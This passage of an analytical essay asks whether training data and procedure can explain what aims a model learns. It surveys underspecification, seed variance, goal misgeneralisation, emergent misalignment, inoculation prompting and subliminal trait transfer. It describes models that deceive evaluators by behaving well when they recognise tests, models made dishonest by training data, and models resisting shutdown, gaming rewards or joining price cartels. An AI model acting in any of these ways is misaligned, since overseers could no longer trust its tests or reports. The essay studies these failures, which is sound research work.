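An aim, in this argument, is whatever result the model's computation steers its choices towards, and the argument does not assume that the model is conscious. The first two premises follow the mathematics of training closely. If two settings of the weights, *w* and *w*′, give the same output for every training example, they have the same average loss:

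$$f_w(x_i) = f_{w'}(x_i)\ \text{for all } i \quad\Rightarrow\quad R(w) = R(w')$$

The loss therefore gives no grounds for preferring one to the other. A simple version of this problem can occur even in networks without aims. Rudin describes a medical network that picked up on the word "portable" in x-ray images instead of their medical content. Presumably this worked because hospitals use portable machines for patients too ill to move. A network that relies on the word and one that relies on the appearance of the lungs could give the same answers until someone tests them on images without the label.

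The shipping experiments of 2026 are newer evidence for the second and third premises. The models were trained on cases where the fairness charter and the lowest price favored the same crew. When the two conflicted, models with different earlier training made different choices. But these experiments also suggest that the conclusion is too strong. The models differed because of the documents they had seen earlier, and a complete training record would list those documents. A record can therefore provide evidence that one aim is more likely than another, even if it cannot establish which aim a model has. How much uncertainty remains depends on whether the same data and procedure can produce models with different aims.

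*The Urgency of Interpretability* (2025), by Anthropic's chief executive, Amodei, gives a less formal version of the argument. He repeats a colleague's remark that AI systems are "grown more than they are built". Developers choose the architecture, the broad type of data and the training method, much as a gardener chooses the species, the water and the trellis, but the mechanisms that emerge are hard to predict or explain. He worries most that training could produce a tendency to deceive people or seek power, and that developers who do not understand the mechanisms will struggle to rule this out.

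When Amodei published the essay in April 2025, he saw no solid evidence of such tendencies in real-world use, only in somewhat artificial experiments. He found the theoretical arguments vague and sympathised with both sides. He also has a commercial interest in interpretability, since he says Anthropic will try to gain a unique advantage from it. None of this affects the logic of the numbered argument, but it should affect how likely people think the worst case is.

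### Testing on new cases

Defenders of process explanations can accept that training leaves some aims indistinguishable and propose tests to tell them apart. For the shipping model, the developers can write cases in which the charter and the price conflict. For the x-ray network, they can cover the word. A training record helps because it shows which cues always appeared together in the data, and so which ones the tests need to separate.

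However, people can test only for the alternatives they think of. The pneumonia team might never have thought to test for chest pain. Even so, developers who test a model in many new settings may find a difference that nobody predicted, and they can keep checking its results after release.

Amodei thinks behavioural tests are least reliable for detecting deception. A model that aims to deceive its developers would behave well whenever it recognised a test, so its results would not distinguish it from a model with good aims. He compares such tests to asking someone whether they are a terrorist, which may reveal something but is "very obviously unreliable". Developers can disguise their tests, but they then have to be sure the model doesn't recognise them.

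This objection is weak for the lender's network, which takes sixty facts about a borrower and produces one number. Nothing in its input shows whether a customer or a regulator supplied the facts. The lender should worry about accidental shortcuts, which it can look for by testing. The objection is much more serious for a chatbot that can read long documents, use tools and detect signs that its situation is artificial.

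Amodei would like developers to examine such a model's internals as an independent check, which he compares to a test set. Training a model to look good on the check would destroy the check's value, because the model might learn to pass without its aims improving. He also warns against consulting the check too often while adjusting one model, since each adjustment passes a little information from the check into training. In 2025 he was willing to bet that such inspection would reliably diagnose problems in very advanced models within five to ten years. An outsider who wanted to rely on it would still need a record of the training, because they could not tell from the finished model whether the developers had kept the check separate from training.

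## Whether the same data and procedure give the same model

Training a network involves chance, because the starting weights and usually the order of the examples are random. Both are determined by a random seed, a number that developers often pick without much thought. If the lender trained its network twice with different seeds, it would get two different sets of weights. If the two networks then treated some applicants differently, the lender could not explain the difference by citing its data and procedure, which were the same for both. The safety argument that a training record cannot show which aim a model has learned also depends on how much models trained on the same data with the same procedure can differ.

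### Underspecification

D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020), in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, call a training pipeline underspecified if it could return many different models that do about equally well on new cases of the kind it trained on. Suppose *R*(*f*) is the average loss of model *f* on such cases, *R*min is the lowest loss any available model achieves, and ε is a small tolerance. The pipeline might then return any member of the set

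$$\mathcal{F}^* = \{\, f : R(f) \le R_{min} + \epsilon \,\}$$

and ordinary testing would not tell the members apart. Their paper is the usual source for the term, although they point out that researchers had studied the idea before under other names.

They contrast this with faults that lie in the data itself, such as the asthma rule. Any accurate model of those hospital records would learn that asthma patients rarely died, so two networks trained on them should share the fault, and the data can explain it. In an underspecified pipeline, the data are compatible with both a good model and a bad one, and an arbitrary factor determines which one the developers get.

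In one experiment, researchers ran the last stage of training ten times for a network that detects diabetic eye disease, changing only that stage's random starting weights. The resulting networks' scores varied more on images from a type of camera absent from training than on the standard test. Only 287 images came from the new camera, but sampling noise would produce a difference this large less than 1 percent of the time. A similar experiment on skin conditions gave weaker evidence. Accuracy varied between runs for some skin types, but small samples could plausibly explain the variation for all but one of them.

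They also trained 100 language models to judge how similar two sentences are. All 100 agreed well with human judges, with correlations between 0.87 and 0.90. They then checked whether each model rated "a doctor is walking" as more similar to "a man is walking" or to "a woman is walking", and did the same for other professions. The correlation between these ratings and the real share of women in each profession was about 0.7 in some models and 0.3 in others. An employer using one of these models could not tell from the training recipe how strongly the model linked gender with profession.

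### One hundred runs of one recipe

McCoy, Min and Linzen (2019), in *BERTs of a feather do not generalize together*, fine-tuned BERT, an early language model, 100 times to decide whether one sentence follows from another. All 100 runs began with the same BERT weights and used the same examples. Only the order of the examples and the starting weights of a small final layer varied.

The researchers tested every model on ordinary sentence pairs and on a challenge set. In the part of the challenge set shown here, the second sentence of each pair reuses words from the first but does not follow from it. A model that relies on shared words to predict whether one sentence follows from another gets these pairs wrong. Guessing would score 50 percent.

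| Test | Example | Lowest score | Highest score | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary pairs | "Finally she turned back to him" / "She turned to him" | 83.6% | 84.8% | 84% |
| Subject and object swapped | "The doctor visited the lawyer" / "The lawyer visited the doctor" | 0% | 66% | 19% |
| Extra phrase | "The tourist by the manager saw the artists" / "The artists saw the manager" | 4% | 76% | 41% |
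| Passive | "The student was stopped by the doctor" / "The student stopped the doctor" | 0% | 4% | 1% |

The training recipe explains some of these results well. Every run failed on passives, so the cause must be something the runs shared. But the recipe cannot explain why one model almost always wrongly infers that the lawyer visited the doctor, while another usually gets this right. The ordinary test would not have revealed this difference either, because the best and worst models scored within 1.2 points of each other on it.

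The models also seem to have learned different methods. *Understanding the Inner Workings of Language Models Through Representation Dissimilarity* (2023) describes one group that used the structure of the sentence and another that treated it roughly as a bag of words. It cites a finding that the two groups lie in separate basins of the loss, which are regions of good weight settings separated by worse ones. McCoy and colleagues suspect that training is equally likely to settle in many such regions, so small chance differences determine where it ends up.

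### Whether larger models vary less

BERT is tiny by current standards, and larger models might vary less between training runs. Average loss already varied little in small models. *Straight to Zero* (2025) reports that when a model of 111 million weights was trained five times, its loss on new text barely changed, except at the highest learning rates. *PolyPythias* (2025) reports on 50 complete training runs, ten at each of five sizes from 14 million to 410 million weights. The course of training was highly consistent, apart from some outliers. *Measuring Task-Agnostic Training Data Influence Across Language Model Pretraining* (2026) reports that one of these outliers failed to learn at all.

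But two models can have the same average loss and make different predictions. Fehlauer, Mahowald and Pimentel (2025), in *Convergence and Divergence of Language Models under Different Random Seeds*, compared the probabilities that models from the *PolyPythias* collection gave to each possible next token *s*. Their measure of the difference between two models is the Kullback–Leibler divergence:

$$\mathrm{KL}(p\,\|\,q) = \sum_{s} p(s)\,\log\frac{p(s)}{q(s)}$$

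It is 0 if the models agree exactly. It is about 0.51 if one model gives "doctor" and "lawyer" a probability of 0.5 each and the other gives them 0.9 and 0.1.

The models' predictions grew more alike at first, as the models learned how common each word is. The predictions then diverged sharply when the models began to use context, even though every model was improving. Later they slowly converged again. Larger models converged faster, while the smallest ended about as far apart as they had started. On rare words, predictions differed more at the end of training than at the beginning.

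Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2025), in *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, found a similar effect of size on a skill. They randomized the last attention layer and the output layer of a finished language model, then retrained it on news mixed with multiple-choice questions, using 80 different seeds. With 10 percent of questions in the mix, models of 0.5 billion weights split into two clusters, one that could answer in the right format and one that could not. At 1.5 billion weights, all the models could, but they split in the same way when the mix contained fewer questions. In this experiment, scale reduced the amount of relevant data needed for consistent results, but below that amount the outcome still depended on the seed.

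Recent evidence from larger models is also mixed. *Synthetic Pre-pretraining Survives Scale, but Not as a Grammatical Prior* (2026) tested whether training a language model on artificial sequences first improves it. Across three seeds, the benefit on general tasks was steady, at 1.7 to 1.9 points. The effect on a grammar test ranged from a loss of 0.3 to a gain of 0.9, so a single run could have shown either a loss or a gain.

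*Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (2026) describes fine-tuning a 35-billion-parameter model to reason in Greek. The researchers trained it with three random seeds, and each resulting model always reasoned in Greek. But the share of questions on which the model never gave its answer in the requested form ranged from 3 to 41 percent, and accuracy varied more between seeds than with any change the researchers made to the data or recipe. They do not know whether the model's design, which sends each token through only some of its parts, increased the variation. Many experiments on training choices use one run per condition, and this result is a reason for caution about them, because a small difference between two runs may be due to the seed.

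Older results were already mixed on whether larger networks vary less from run to run. D'Amour and colleagues compared a standard image network with a larger one trained on far more pictures. Two separately trained copies of the standard network disagreed on 51 percent of photographs of objects in unusual settings, while two copies of the larger one disagreed on 25 percent. Yet the larger network's overall accuracy on those photographs varied more between runs. *On the Variance of Neural Network Training* (2023) reports that the larger of two BERT models was much less stable when each was fine-tuned 1,000 times.

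Larger models seem to agree more about whatever their training covers well. There is much less evidence that they agree about rare or unfamiliar cases, where we most need a process explanation to support predictions. Zhao and colleagues note that training large models from many seeds is prohibitively expensive, and none of these studies repeats the full training of a model the size of a leading chatbot.

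Some patterns may hold even where individual results vary. Mukherjee, Goel and colleagues (2026), in *Is Persona Generalization Predictable?*, fine-tuned five language models on unsafe medical advice, using many different settings. The models gave unsafe answers at very different rates. But those that gave more unsafe medical advice also gave more unsafe advice about do-it-yourself jobs, and after a mathematical transformation, the two rates followed roughly the same line for all the models. An engineer could use that line to estimate a model's rate of unsafe do-it-yourself advice from its rate of unsafe medical advice, but she would first have to test the finished model on medical questions.

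### Refused by one network and approved by the other

Suppose the lender trains two networks, A and B, on the same loans with different seeds. It applies its limit to each network's output to get a yes or a no. Each network misclassifies 1,000 of 10,000 applicants, counting both the good borrowers it refuses and the defaulters it approves. The lender considers them equally good and keeps A.

If both networks are right about someone, they agree. If both are wrong, they also agree, because there is only one wrong answer. They disagree only where exactly one of them is wrong, so the number of disagreements is

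$$D = E_A + E_B - 2E_{AB}$$

where *E*A and *E*B are the errors of each network and *E*AB is the number of errors they share. If they share 600 errors, each has 400 of its own, and they disagree about 800 people. If they share none, they disagree about 2,000, which is the maximum. Suppose also that both refuse the same number of people in total. Then A refuses half of those 2,000 and B refuses the other half. The lender would have turned down 1,000 people whom it would have approved if it had kept the other run.

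Marx, du Pin Calmon and Ustun (2019), in *Predictive Multiplicity in Classification*, call this predictive multiplicity: a prediction problem allows several models that perform almost equally well but conflict about individuals. They prove a general form of the limit. If the best model has an error rate *R* and a competitor may be worse by up to ε, the share of people on whom they conflict is at most

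$$2R + \epsilon$$

A competitor that was one percentage point less accurate than A could therefore disagree with it about 2,100 applicants.

This is only an upper limit, and ordinary reruns may disagree far less. On average, two of McCoy and colleagues' models disagreed on 6.9 percent of ordinary sentence pairs, when their error rates would have allowed about 32 percent. At the same fraction of their limit, the lender's networks would disagree on roughly 430 people. *Assessing the Macro and Micro Effects of Random Seeds* (2025) illustrates the other extreme with two seeds that each score 60 percent but give the same answer only 20 percent of the time, the lowest agreement possible at that accuracy.

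Marx and colleagues measured how much models of similar accuracy conflict on the COMPAS data, which is used to predict whether defendants will be arrested again. One model that was one percentage point less accurate than the best gave a different prediction for 17 percent of people. For 44 percent, at least one model within that margin disagreed with the best one. The researchers got these figures by searching deliberately for the models that conflict most. When they instead varied some settings in a standard method, the figures were 7 and 10 percent.

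All of these models were linear, and anyone could read the score each one gave to a fact. An interpretable model can therefore be as arbitrary as a network in this respect. The refused woman could read which facts counted against her, but not why the lender used this model instead of an equally accurate one that would have approved her. Marx and colleagues warn that the competing models could also give her contradictory explanations. Even two models that make the same decisions can rate a person very differently. *Predictive Multiplicity in Probabilistic Classification* (2022) gives an example in which one model puts someone's risk at 9.3 percent and another at 40 percent. This difference would matter to a borrower whose interest rate depended on the estimate.

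Loi and colleagues' standard for a justified system allows this, since the lender can meet it by publishing its goals and tests and using network A for everybody. They might reply that a random choice between equally good models is fair, as a lottery can be. Whether it is fair depends partly on who bears the risk. In a dataset on violent crime, Marx and colleagues found that the choice of model could change the prediction for 72.9 percent of African-Americans and 37.2 percent of white people. They think developers should report such figures as they report test errors, and consider giving people with conflicting predictions the favourable one.

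### The agent that ran past the coin

A model can also learn the wrong thing in every run. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) trained an agent to play CoinRun, a simple video game. The agent starts at the left of each level, avoids enemies and obstacles, and earns its only reward by reaching a coin. During training, the coin was always at the far right.

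The researchers then put the coin in random places. The agent still dodged obstacles competently, but it usually ignored the coin and ran to the end of the level. They call this goal misgeneralisation, meaning that an agent keeps its abilities in a new setting but appears to pursue something other than what its developers rewarded. To check whether the agent was aiming for the wall at the end, they made the wall permeable. All 114 times the agent reached it, the agent went through and kept running right.

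Counting coins alone could have hidden the fault. In a later version of the experiment, *CoinRun* (2023), the trained agent got the coin in 59 percent of the test levels, but a baseline agent got it in 55.5 percent. The trained agent therefore probably got most of its coins only because they were on its path.

Langosco and colleagues saw the same behaviour across several seeds, so it was not due to chance. In training, the coin was always at the right-hand end of the level, and running right was apparently easier to learn than seeking the coin. Once someone knows this, the training data explain the fault well, but they are a much poorer basis for predicting it, because they fit both goals equally well. In another experiment, the researchers trained an agent to find a yellow line in a maze and then offered it a red line and a yellow gem. It chose the gem 89 percent of the time, although nothing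 in the training levels favoured colour over shape.

Changing the data repaired the CoinRun agent. When the researchers placed the coin at random in just 2 percent of training levels, the agent became much better at going for it, and randomizing more levels helped further. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) found that spreading the coins over the last fifth of each level was enough for the agent to find them anywhere. In the shipping experiments, 2 percent of the examples also determined which of two motives the model learned, when both fitted all the rest. But in a maze where the reward was cheese in the top right corner, the agent kept using the location as a guide until the researchers had spread the cheese over quite a large area.

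This is a strong example of control over data, and it didn't require understanding the network's weights. But the researchers knew which two things to separate. They had chosen the game to demonstrate this kind of failure, and they found the fault by moving the coin. A developer who had never thought of the coin's position would have had no reason to vary it in training or in a test.

### Recording the seed

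Developers can remove chance from training by recording the seed. With the same seed, data, code and hardware, the lender could in principle repeat its training run and get the same network. So a complete enough description of the data and procedure does determine the model. An auditor could, for example, repeat the run to check that the lender had trained on the loans it claims.

Repeating a run does not explain its result, though. Suppose seed 42 produced A and seed 43 produced B. The lender could truthfully tell the woman that it refused her because it used seed 42, and that it would have approved her with seed 43. On Woodward's account, the seed counts as a cause, since changing it changes the outcome. But knowing this helps with almost no other prediction. Nobody could predict her result under seed 44, because seeds with nearby numbers are no more alike in their effects than any others.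 Zhao and colleagues point out that the same seed does not even carry over to a model of another size, because the two sets of starting weights have no meaningful relation. If the lender dropped the 2020 loans and kept seed 42, the order of the remaining loans would normally change too, so a single rerun could not isolate the effect of those loans.

Scientists sometimes train a model with several random seeds and average the results. Biderman and colleagues observe that this treats the details of each seed as noise rather than as something to explain. Averaging is reasonable if the aim is to understand a training recipe. For example, McCoy and colleagues' recipe produces models that get 19 percent of the swapped sentences right on average, and a theory of training might explain why. But the woman wants to know about the one network the lender uses.

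The lender could make its choice less arbitrary by training 50 networks and averaging their scores, so that no single seed decided anyone's loan. Or it could test all 50 on groups that ordinary tests cover poorly, such as people new to the country, and keep the network that did best. D'Amour and colleagues recommend such stress tests, and their results suggest that a network can pass them without losing accuracy on ordinary cases. The lender would then have a reason for choosing its seed, but that reason would come from testing the finished networks and would apply only to what the tests covered. When D'Amour and colleagues trained 50 copies of an image network, the copies that did best on one kind of damaged picture were not reliably better on another.

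## Whether people can foresee what training data will teach

Developers can truthfully describe the data they chose without having known what it would teach. Suppose the invented lender buys a chatbot and fine-tunes it on 5,000 replies to customers. The lender can reasonably expect the chatbot to pick up the tone and stock phrases of those replies, because effects within the domain of the data are often easy to predict. *Inoculation Prompting* (Tan, Woodruff and colleagues, 2025) trained a model on maths answers written in Spanish and in capital letters, and the model then answered other questions that way too, as one would expect.

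Training side effects, the behaviours that data induces outside its own domain, are harder to predict. If the replies also made the chatbot less truthful about its own mistakes, the lender might be able to cite the replies as the cause afterwards. But the lender would have had to foresee the effect to prevent it by choosing different data.

### Insecure code and unpopular music

In 2025, Jan Betley and colleagues fine-tuned language models to write insecure code and found that the models became misaligned in general, for example becoming more likely to promote anti-human views. The researchers called this emergent misalignment. Tan and colleagues reproduced it with OpenAI's GPT-4.1 and two other models. When researchers used very similar examples without the security flaws, the models did not become misaligned, so fine-tuning on code alone did not cause the misalignment.

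Betley and colleagues also trained a model on insecure code in an educational context, which reduced the effect. An auditor who read only the code would have found security flaws in both datasets and had no reason to expect different results. To predict the difference, she would have had to know that the code's apparent purpose affects what a model learns from it.

The training data in these experiments at least contained something harmful. Tan and colleagues then trained GPT-4.1 on answers that expressed unusual tastes in art, music and literature, such as liking out-of-tune recorder solos. This also made the model misaligned, though less so than insecure code did. Answers expressing popular tastes had no such effect. The researchers suggest that training on the odd answers shifts the model away from its usual helpful, harmless character. This explanation is reasonable in hindsight, but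 few people who read the answers beforehand would have predicted the misalignment.

### Changing what a dataset teaches by reframing it

If the apparent purpose of the data matters, developers can try to change it. In inoculation prompting, they add an instruction to the training examples that asks for the trait they do not want, and leave it out when they use the model. Tan and colleagues added "You always speak in Spanish" to the capitalised Spanish answers, and the trained model answered in English, still often in capitals. When they added "You are a malicious, evil assistant" to the insecure code, the model still learned to write insecure code but showed far less misalignment elsewhere. The same instruction also reduced this wider misalignment in models trained on the unusual tastes and on examples of reward hacking, in which an assistant games the measure of its success.

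The researchers think this works because the instruction makes the unwanted trait less surprising. The usual penalty in training is −log *p*, where *p* is the probability the model gave to the correct next token. If a model gives a Spanish word a probability of 0.01, the penalty is 4.6. If an instruction to speak Spanish raises the probability to 0.9, the penalty falls to 0.1, so training puts little pressure on the model to speak Spanish in general. Consistent with this explanation, an instruction that mentioned subtle errors in the code prevented most of the misalignment, while a similarly worded one that did not mention them failed to do so.

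*Inoculation Prompting* (Wichers, Ebtekar and colleagues, 2025), a separate paper with the same main title, tested the method in four settings. In one, the researchers changed the training prompts to request code that passes the supplied tests but fails on other inputs. The method reduced the unwanted behaviour without much loss of the wanted skills. Instructions that elicited the behaviour more strongly before training were generally better at preventing it when used in training. This gives developers a way to predict which instructions will work, and is some evidence that people are getting better at anticipating what data will teach.

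However, a developer has to suspect a side effect before trying to prevent it. Tan and colleagues already knew that their three datasets caused misalignment. In another experiment, the misaligned behaviour appeared only when a prompt contained a certain unusual token. A training instruction that called the assistant evil did little to prevent the behaviour, but one that also mentioned an unusual token, without naming it, worked well. To write the second instruction, the researchers had to know that such a token existed.

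Inoculation may also hide a side effect instead of removing it. *Conditional misalignment* (2026) reports that GPT-4.1 models inoculated against the effects of insecure code still gave misaligned answers under various standing instructions. The same instructions did not have this effect on the original model or on one trained on secure code. One of them was the inoculation sentence itself, which openly asks for malice, so that result is not very surprising. But Tan and colleagues found that even "You write insecure code", which does not ask for malice and was not used in training, could bring the misalignment back. They call this result mysterious. A developer could therefore inoculate a model, see it pass the standard tests, and still be wrong about how it would behave under a customer's own instructions.

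### Traits that pass through unrelated data

An auditor can at least find the flaws in insecure code by reading it. In *Subliminal Learning*, Cloud, Le and colleagues described side effects that reading the training data would not reveal. They gave a "teacher" model a trait, such as a preference for owls, and had it produce number sequences. They removed any references to the trait and then trained a "student" model on the numbers. The student acquired the preference. The peer-reviewed version, *Language models transmit behavioural traits through hidden signals in data*, appeared in *Nature* in April 2026.

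In one experiment, student models trained on numbers generated by a teacher model that favoured owls chose owls as their favourite animal 48 percentage points more often than before. Misaligned teachers also passed on misalignment, even after the researchers had filtered out numbers with negative associations. According to Nature Asia, the researchers caution that favourite animals and trees are simple traits, and that more complex ones need further study.

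Cloud and colleagues report that the effect occurs only when the teacher and student share the same base model, and so begin with the same weights. Liu, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning as Trait-Direction Drift*, offer an account of why this matters. For any sequence of numbers *r*, they measure how much more probable it becomes when a model has an instruction to love owls. Put simply, the gap is

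$$G(r) = \log P(r \mid \text{owl instruction}) - \log P(r \mid \text{neutral instruction})$$

If the instruction raises the probability of a sequence from 0.0010 to 0.0011, the gap is about 0.1. Some gaps are negative, but the average over the teacher's output is a Kullback–Leibler divergence, so it is positive whenever the instruction changes the output.

Before training, the student is the same model as the teacher without the owl instruction, so it has the same gaps. Training makes the teacher's sequences more probable, and one way to do that is to change the student roughly as the instruction would have changed it. A model with different weights has different gaps, so training on the same numbers makes it favor owls much less reliably. This fits the researchers' finding that transfer between different models was much weaker.

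The account also explains why a careful reader would miss the signal. When the researchers trained on single examples, the correlation between an example's gap and its effect on the student was 0.05 to 0.27. When they trained students on groups of examples with larger or smaller gaps, the correlation after 200 steps was 0.77 to 0.85. The later figures come from only ten training runs each, but they suggest that a trait can build up from thousands of examples when almost none of them looks significant, even to someone using the right measure.

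The trait and the numbers might still be related in meaning. For instance, a model told to love cats might use more nines because people say cats have nine lives. Hadley and Gultepe (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is Non-Semantic Distillation*, tested this by adding random noise to a model's weights and using the same noisy copy as both teacher and student. The noise should have weakened the effect if it depended on meaning, but the effect became 1.9 times as strong in one model and 1.3 times as strong in another. They infer that arbitrary connections in the weights play a key role, though they say this does not prove they are the only cause. If they are right, nobody could predict the effect from the meaning of the data alone.

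### Paraphrases that contradict the trait

Many developers train chatbots on text that other models have written or rewritten. *You Didn't Have to Say it like That* (Gisler, He and Qiu, 2026) therefore tests ordinary sentences instead of lists of random numbers, which few developers use to train chatbots. The researchers told a small OpenAI model, GPT-4.1 nano, to love a certain animal and had it write many paraphrases of 1,000 sentences unrelated to animals. Another model checked that each paraphrase kept the original meaning, and a filter removed words associated with the animal. The researchers then trained a fresh copy of GPT-4.1 nano on 10,000 of the remaining paraphrases and compared it with a copy trained on paraphrases from a model that hadn't been given the instruction.

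They then repeated the experiment for two of the animals with disparaging sentences about them, such as one that called dolphins vicious bullies. The table shows how much more often the student named the teacher's favourite, in percentage points.

| Teacher's favourite | Unrelated sentences | Sentences against the animal |
|---|---|---|
| Dolphin | 19.1 | 18.1 |
| Eagle | 11.1 | 12.8 |
| Owl | 3.6 (not significant) | Not tested |
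| Elephant | 2.6 | Not tested |
| Wolf | 2.1 | Not tested |

The second dataset made the student like dolphins more, although anyone who read it would expect the opposite effect, if any. Mentioning dolphins does not explain the increase, since an ordinary teacher's paraphrases of the same hostile sentences made no significant difference. In a second check, only 0.3 percent of the dolphin-loving teacher's accepted paraphrases softened or reversed the criticism.

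Gisler and colleagues tested only one model, and only two of the five animals showed a strong effect. They also didn't have people check the paraphrases, so subtle differences in meaning may have remained. But the result suggests that a useful process explanation should cover the source of text as well as its content. The researchers point out that developers could still track which model produced their data and test that model for unwanted traits. If the lender had used a chatbot to draft its 5,000 replies, an auditor might learn more by testing that chatbot than by reading every reply.

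### Whether subliminal learning depends on the training method

In June 2026, Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, argued that the effect is fragile and comes from a particular way of fine-tuning. Full fine-tuning can change every weight. LoRA (low-rank adaptation) leaves the original weights *W*₀ alone and trains two much smaller tables of numbers, *A* and *B*:

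$$W = W_0 + \frac{\alpha}{r} BA$$

The rank *r* sets the size of the add-on, and α scales its effect. For a 4,000 by 4,000 table of weights, full fine-tuning adjusts 16 million numbers, while LoRA with a rank of 8 adjusts 64,000.

The researchers found that in small open-weight models, traits generally passed best at middling ranks. A preference for cats was strongest at rank 8 and one for eagles at rank 64, while a preference for dolphins did not pass at any rank. With full fine-tuning, the effect disappeared. The effect also depended on the standing instruction. One model trained on numbers from a teacher that preferred wolves named wolves in 50 percent of its answers when given the standing instruction used in training, but in only 13 percent when given none, compared with an original rate of 9 percent.

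These results are good evidence that subliminal learning is less general than the first reports might suggest, but they do not show what happens in commercial systems. The most consistent effects have come from OpenAI's fine-tuning service, which Gisler and colleagues also used. OpenAI does not disclose how that service trains models, and Nief and colleagues acknowledge that they could not study it. They also note that LoRA is common in commercial fine-tuning services, so an artefact of LoRA could still affect many models.

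Later papers have found the effect in more settings. Nief and colleagues did not see it in Llama 3.1, an open model from Meta, but Hadley and Gultepe found that Llama 3.1 students chose the teacher's animal almost every time. Hadley and Gultepe used three times as many training examples and chose their training settings by a systematic search. Both they and Liu and colleagues trained their students with LoRA, so neither paper tests the claim that full fine-tuning removes the effect.

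*Cross-Trait Transfer in Subliminal Learning* (Zhao and Zhong, 2026) also used LoRA, with five open models, and measured how training on one trait changes the probability of others. For example, a teacher told to love emerald could raise a student's probability of naming green by a larger factor than its probability of naming emerald. In 75 percent of 900 comparisons, some other trait gained more than the teacher's own. The gains tended to go to similar traits, so the pattern is partly predictable. But a developer who knew of a teacher's bias and tested the student only for that bias could miss a larger change in a related one.

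The dispute matters less for a process explanation than it may seem. If Nief and colleagues are right, developers may be able to avoid subliminal learning by using full fine-tuning, which would be a valuable form of control. But it would also mean that the same numbers can have a strong effect or almost none, depending on the rank or the standing instruction. The data alone would then be a poor basis for predicting what a model will learn, and developers would need to understand the effects of details that few auditors would think to ask about.

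### How well researchers predicted side effects

These experiments show that training data can surprise people, but they do not measure how often people predict its effects correctly. In *Mass Producing Training Data with Surprising Side Effects*, Ye, Steinhardt and colleagues (2026) asked 25 machine-learning researchers to predict side effects from the data. They excluded four who failed an attention check, leaving 168 guesses by 21 people about 64 small datasets.

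For each dataset, participants saw ten training examples and could open all 150. They then chose which of eight behaviours the data would induce. The options included resisting shutdown, acting distressed and answering as if it were the nineteenth century. Participants typically spent 2.6 minutes on a dataset and opened more examples about a third of the time.

Many datasets induced several of the eight behaviours, so Ye and colleagues counted a guess as correct if it named any behaviour the dataset induced. They also reported a stricter score that counted only the intended behaviour.

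| Who guessed | Named any behaviour the data induced | Named the intended behaviour |
|---|---|---|
| Random guesser | 50% | 12.5% |
| Machine-learning researchers | 63% | 21% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 86% | 57% |

The researchers did only slightly better than chance on both scores. They tended to be more accurate when they were more confident, and they described most of their answers as educated guesses.

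Ye and colleagues took the 64 datasets from a collection of 6,575 that they had assembled by searching for data with surprising side effects. Developers do not choose their data this way, so the 63 percent does not estimate how often experts can predict the effects of ordinary training data. Experts would presumably do better on a typical dataset, although the 64 varied in how surprising they were. The collection shows that someone who looks for surprising datasets can find thousands, but nobody knows what share of ordinary datasets are like them.

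The model's 86 percent should also be read with caution. When GPT-5.6 Sol did not name the intended behaviour, it usually answered "resisting shutdown", which 67 percent of the datasets induced. Always giving that answer would have scored about 67 percent, slightly more than the human experts scored. The stricter score is therefore a better comparison, and the model's lead is even larger on it. But Ye and colleagues had used guesses from three models, including GPT-5.6 Sol, to rate how surprising each dataset was, and they chose the 64 datasets to cover a range of those ratings. The model's accuracy could be quite different on another mix.

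In other respects, the test was easier than a developer's job. The participants knew that every dataset had a side effect and could choose from a list of eight, while a developer has no such list and doesn't know whether there is a side effect. The datasets were also tiny compared with those used in commercial training, where several sources might together produce an effect. But a developer can spend weeks on a dataset instead of minutes, and can train a small model on it to see what happens.

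### Business skills and honesty in Claude Opus 4.7

Training data has also had an unintended effect on a released model. Ye and colleagues cite Claude Opus 4.7, whose training included a dataset meant to teach business skills. Anthropic found that this dataset had made the model more dishonest, a problem that appeared after deployment. *Anthropic Opus 4.8 Leaps Forward*, an article from DeepLearning.AI, reports that the company left the dataset out of training for the next model, Opus 4.8. The dataset had also covered resisting other AI systems that try to exploit the model.

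Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Opus 4.8 reports that the model's honesty when working on tasks by itself was "markedly improved", and that it failed to report flawed code much less often than any earlier Claude model. But it was somewhat less robust than Opus 4.7 in several settings where it acted with tools, including against prompt injection, in which someone hides instructions in material that the model reads. Anthropic says that its other safeguards close this gap in practice. *Claude Opus 4.8 The System Card*, a commentary on LessWrong, says the missing training is the likely reason for the decline in robustness.

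The training may also have made Opus 4.8 worse at business. Andon Labs' *Opus 4.8 on Vending-Bench* (2026) tested the model on a long simulation in which it tries to make as much money as possible. It did much worse than earlier Opus and Sonnet models, but Andon Labs found none of the deceptive or power-seeking behaviour it had seen in recent models. Opus 4.8 still took part in price cartels, though less than before.

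These comparisons cannot show how much of the change came from removing one component, because Opus 4.8 may differ from Opus 4.7 in many other ways. Andon Labs had also seen deception from Opus 4.6, so the business data in Opus 4.7 was probably not the only source of this behaviour, unless Anthropic had used similar data before. The claim that the data contributed to dishonesty comes from Anthropic, which can compare versions of its own models in ways outsiders cannot.

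Anthropic released a model with a side effect it did not want, even though it had strong reasons to want an honest model, employed people who study side effects, and had full access to the data. Ye and colleagues describe the data as looking like ordinary material unrelated to the effect. Someone bargaining with a hostile opponent may gain by concealing things, but anyone who suspected the data for that reason would also have to suspect a great deal of useful training.

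An outsider would have been even less likely to predict it. The training data section of the Opus 4.8 system card mentions public web text, public and private datasets, and synthetic data from other models, and says that Anthropic then fine-tuned the model to follow its constitution. It does not list the skills the fine-tuning covered or name the models that wrote the synthetic data. If subliminal learning affects training at this scale, which models wrote that data could matter a good deal.

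The case also shows that a process explanation can help fix a fault after it appears. Once Anthropic had linked the dishonesty to a component of the training, it could leave that component out, knowing roughly which skills the model might lose. This required tracing the behaviour to its source in the data, which is a separate problem from predicting the behaviour in advance.

### Whether better forecasting would be enough

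Defenders of process explanations can reply that forecasting is improving. An AI model already predicts side effects better than human experts, and Ye and colleagues hope researchers will use their collection to train better forecasters. Their results also give some reason to think that the data holds information a forecaster could use. They found the datasets by training one small model, but 72 percent of the datasets induced the same behaviour in all five of the other models they tried, which would be unlikely if side effects depended mostly on the peculiarities of one model.

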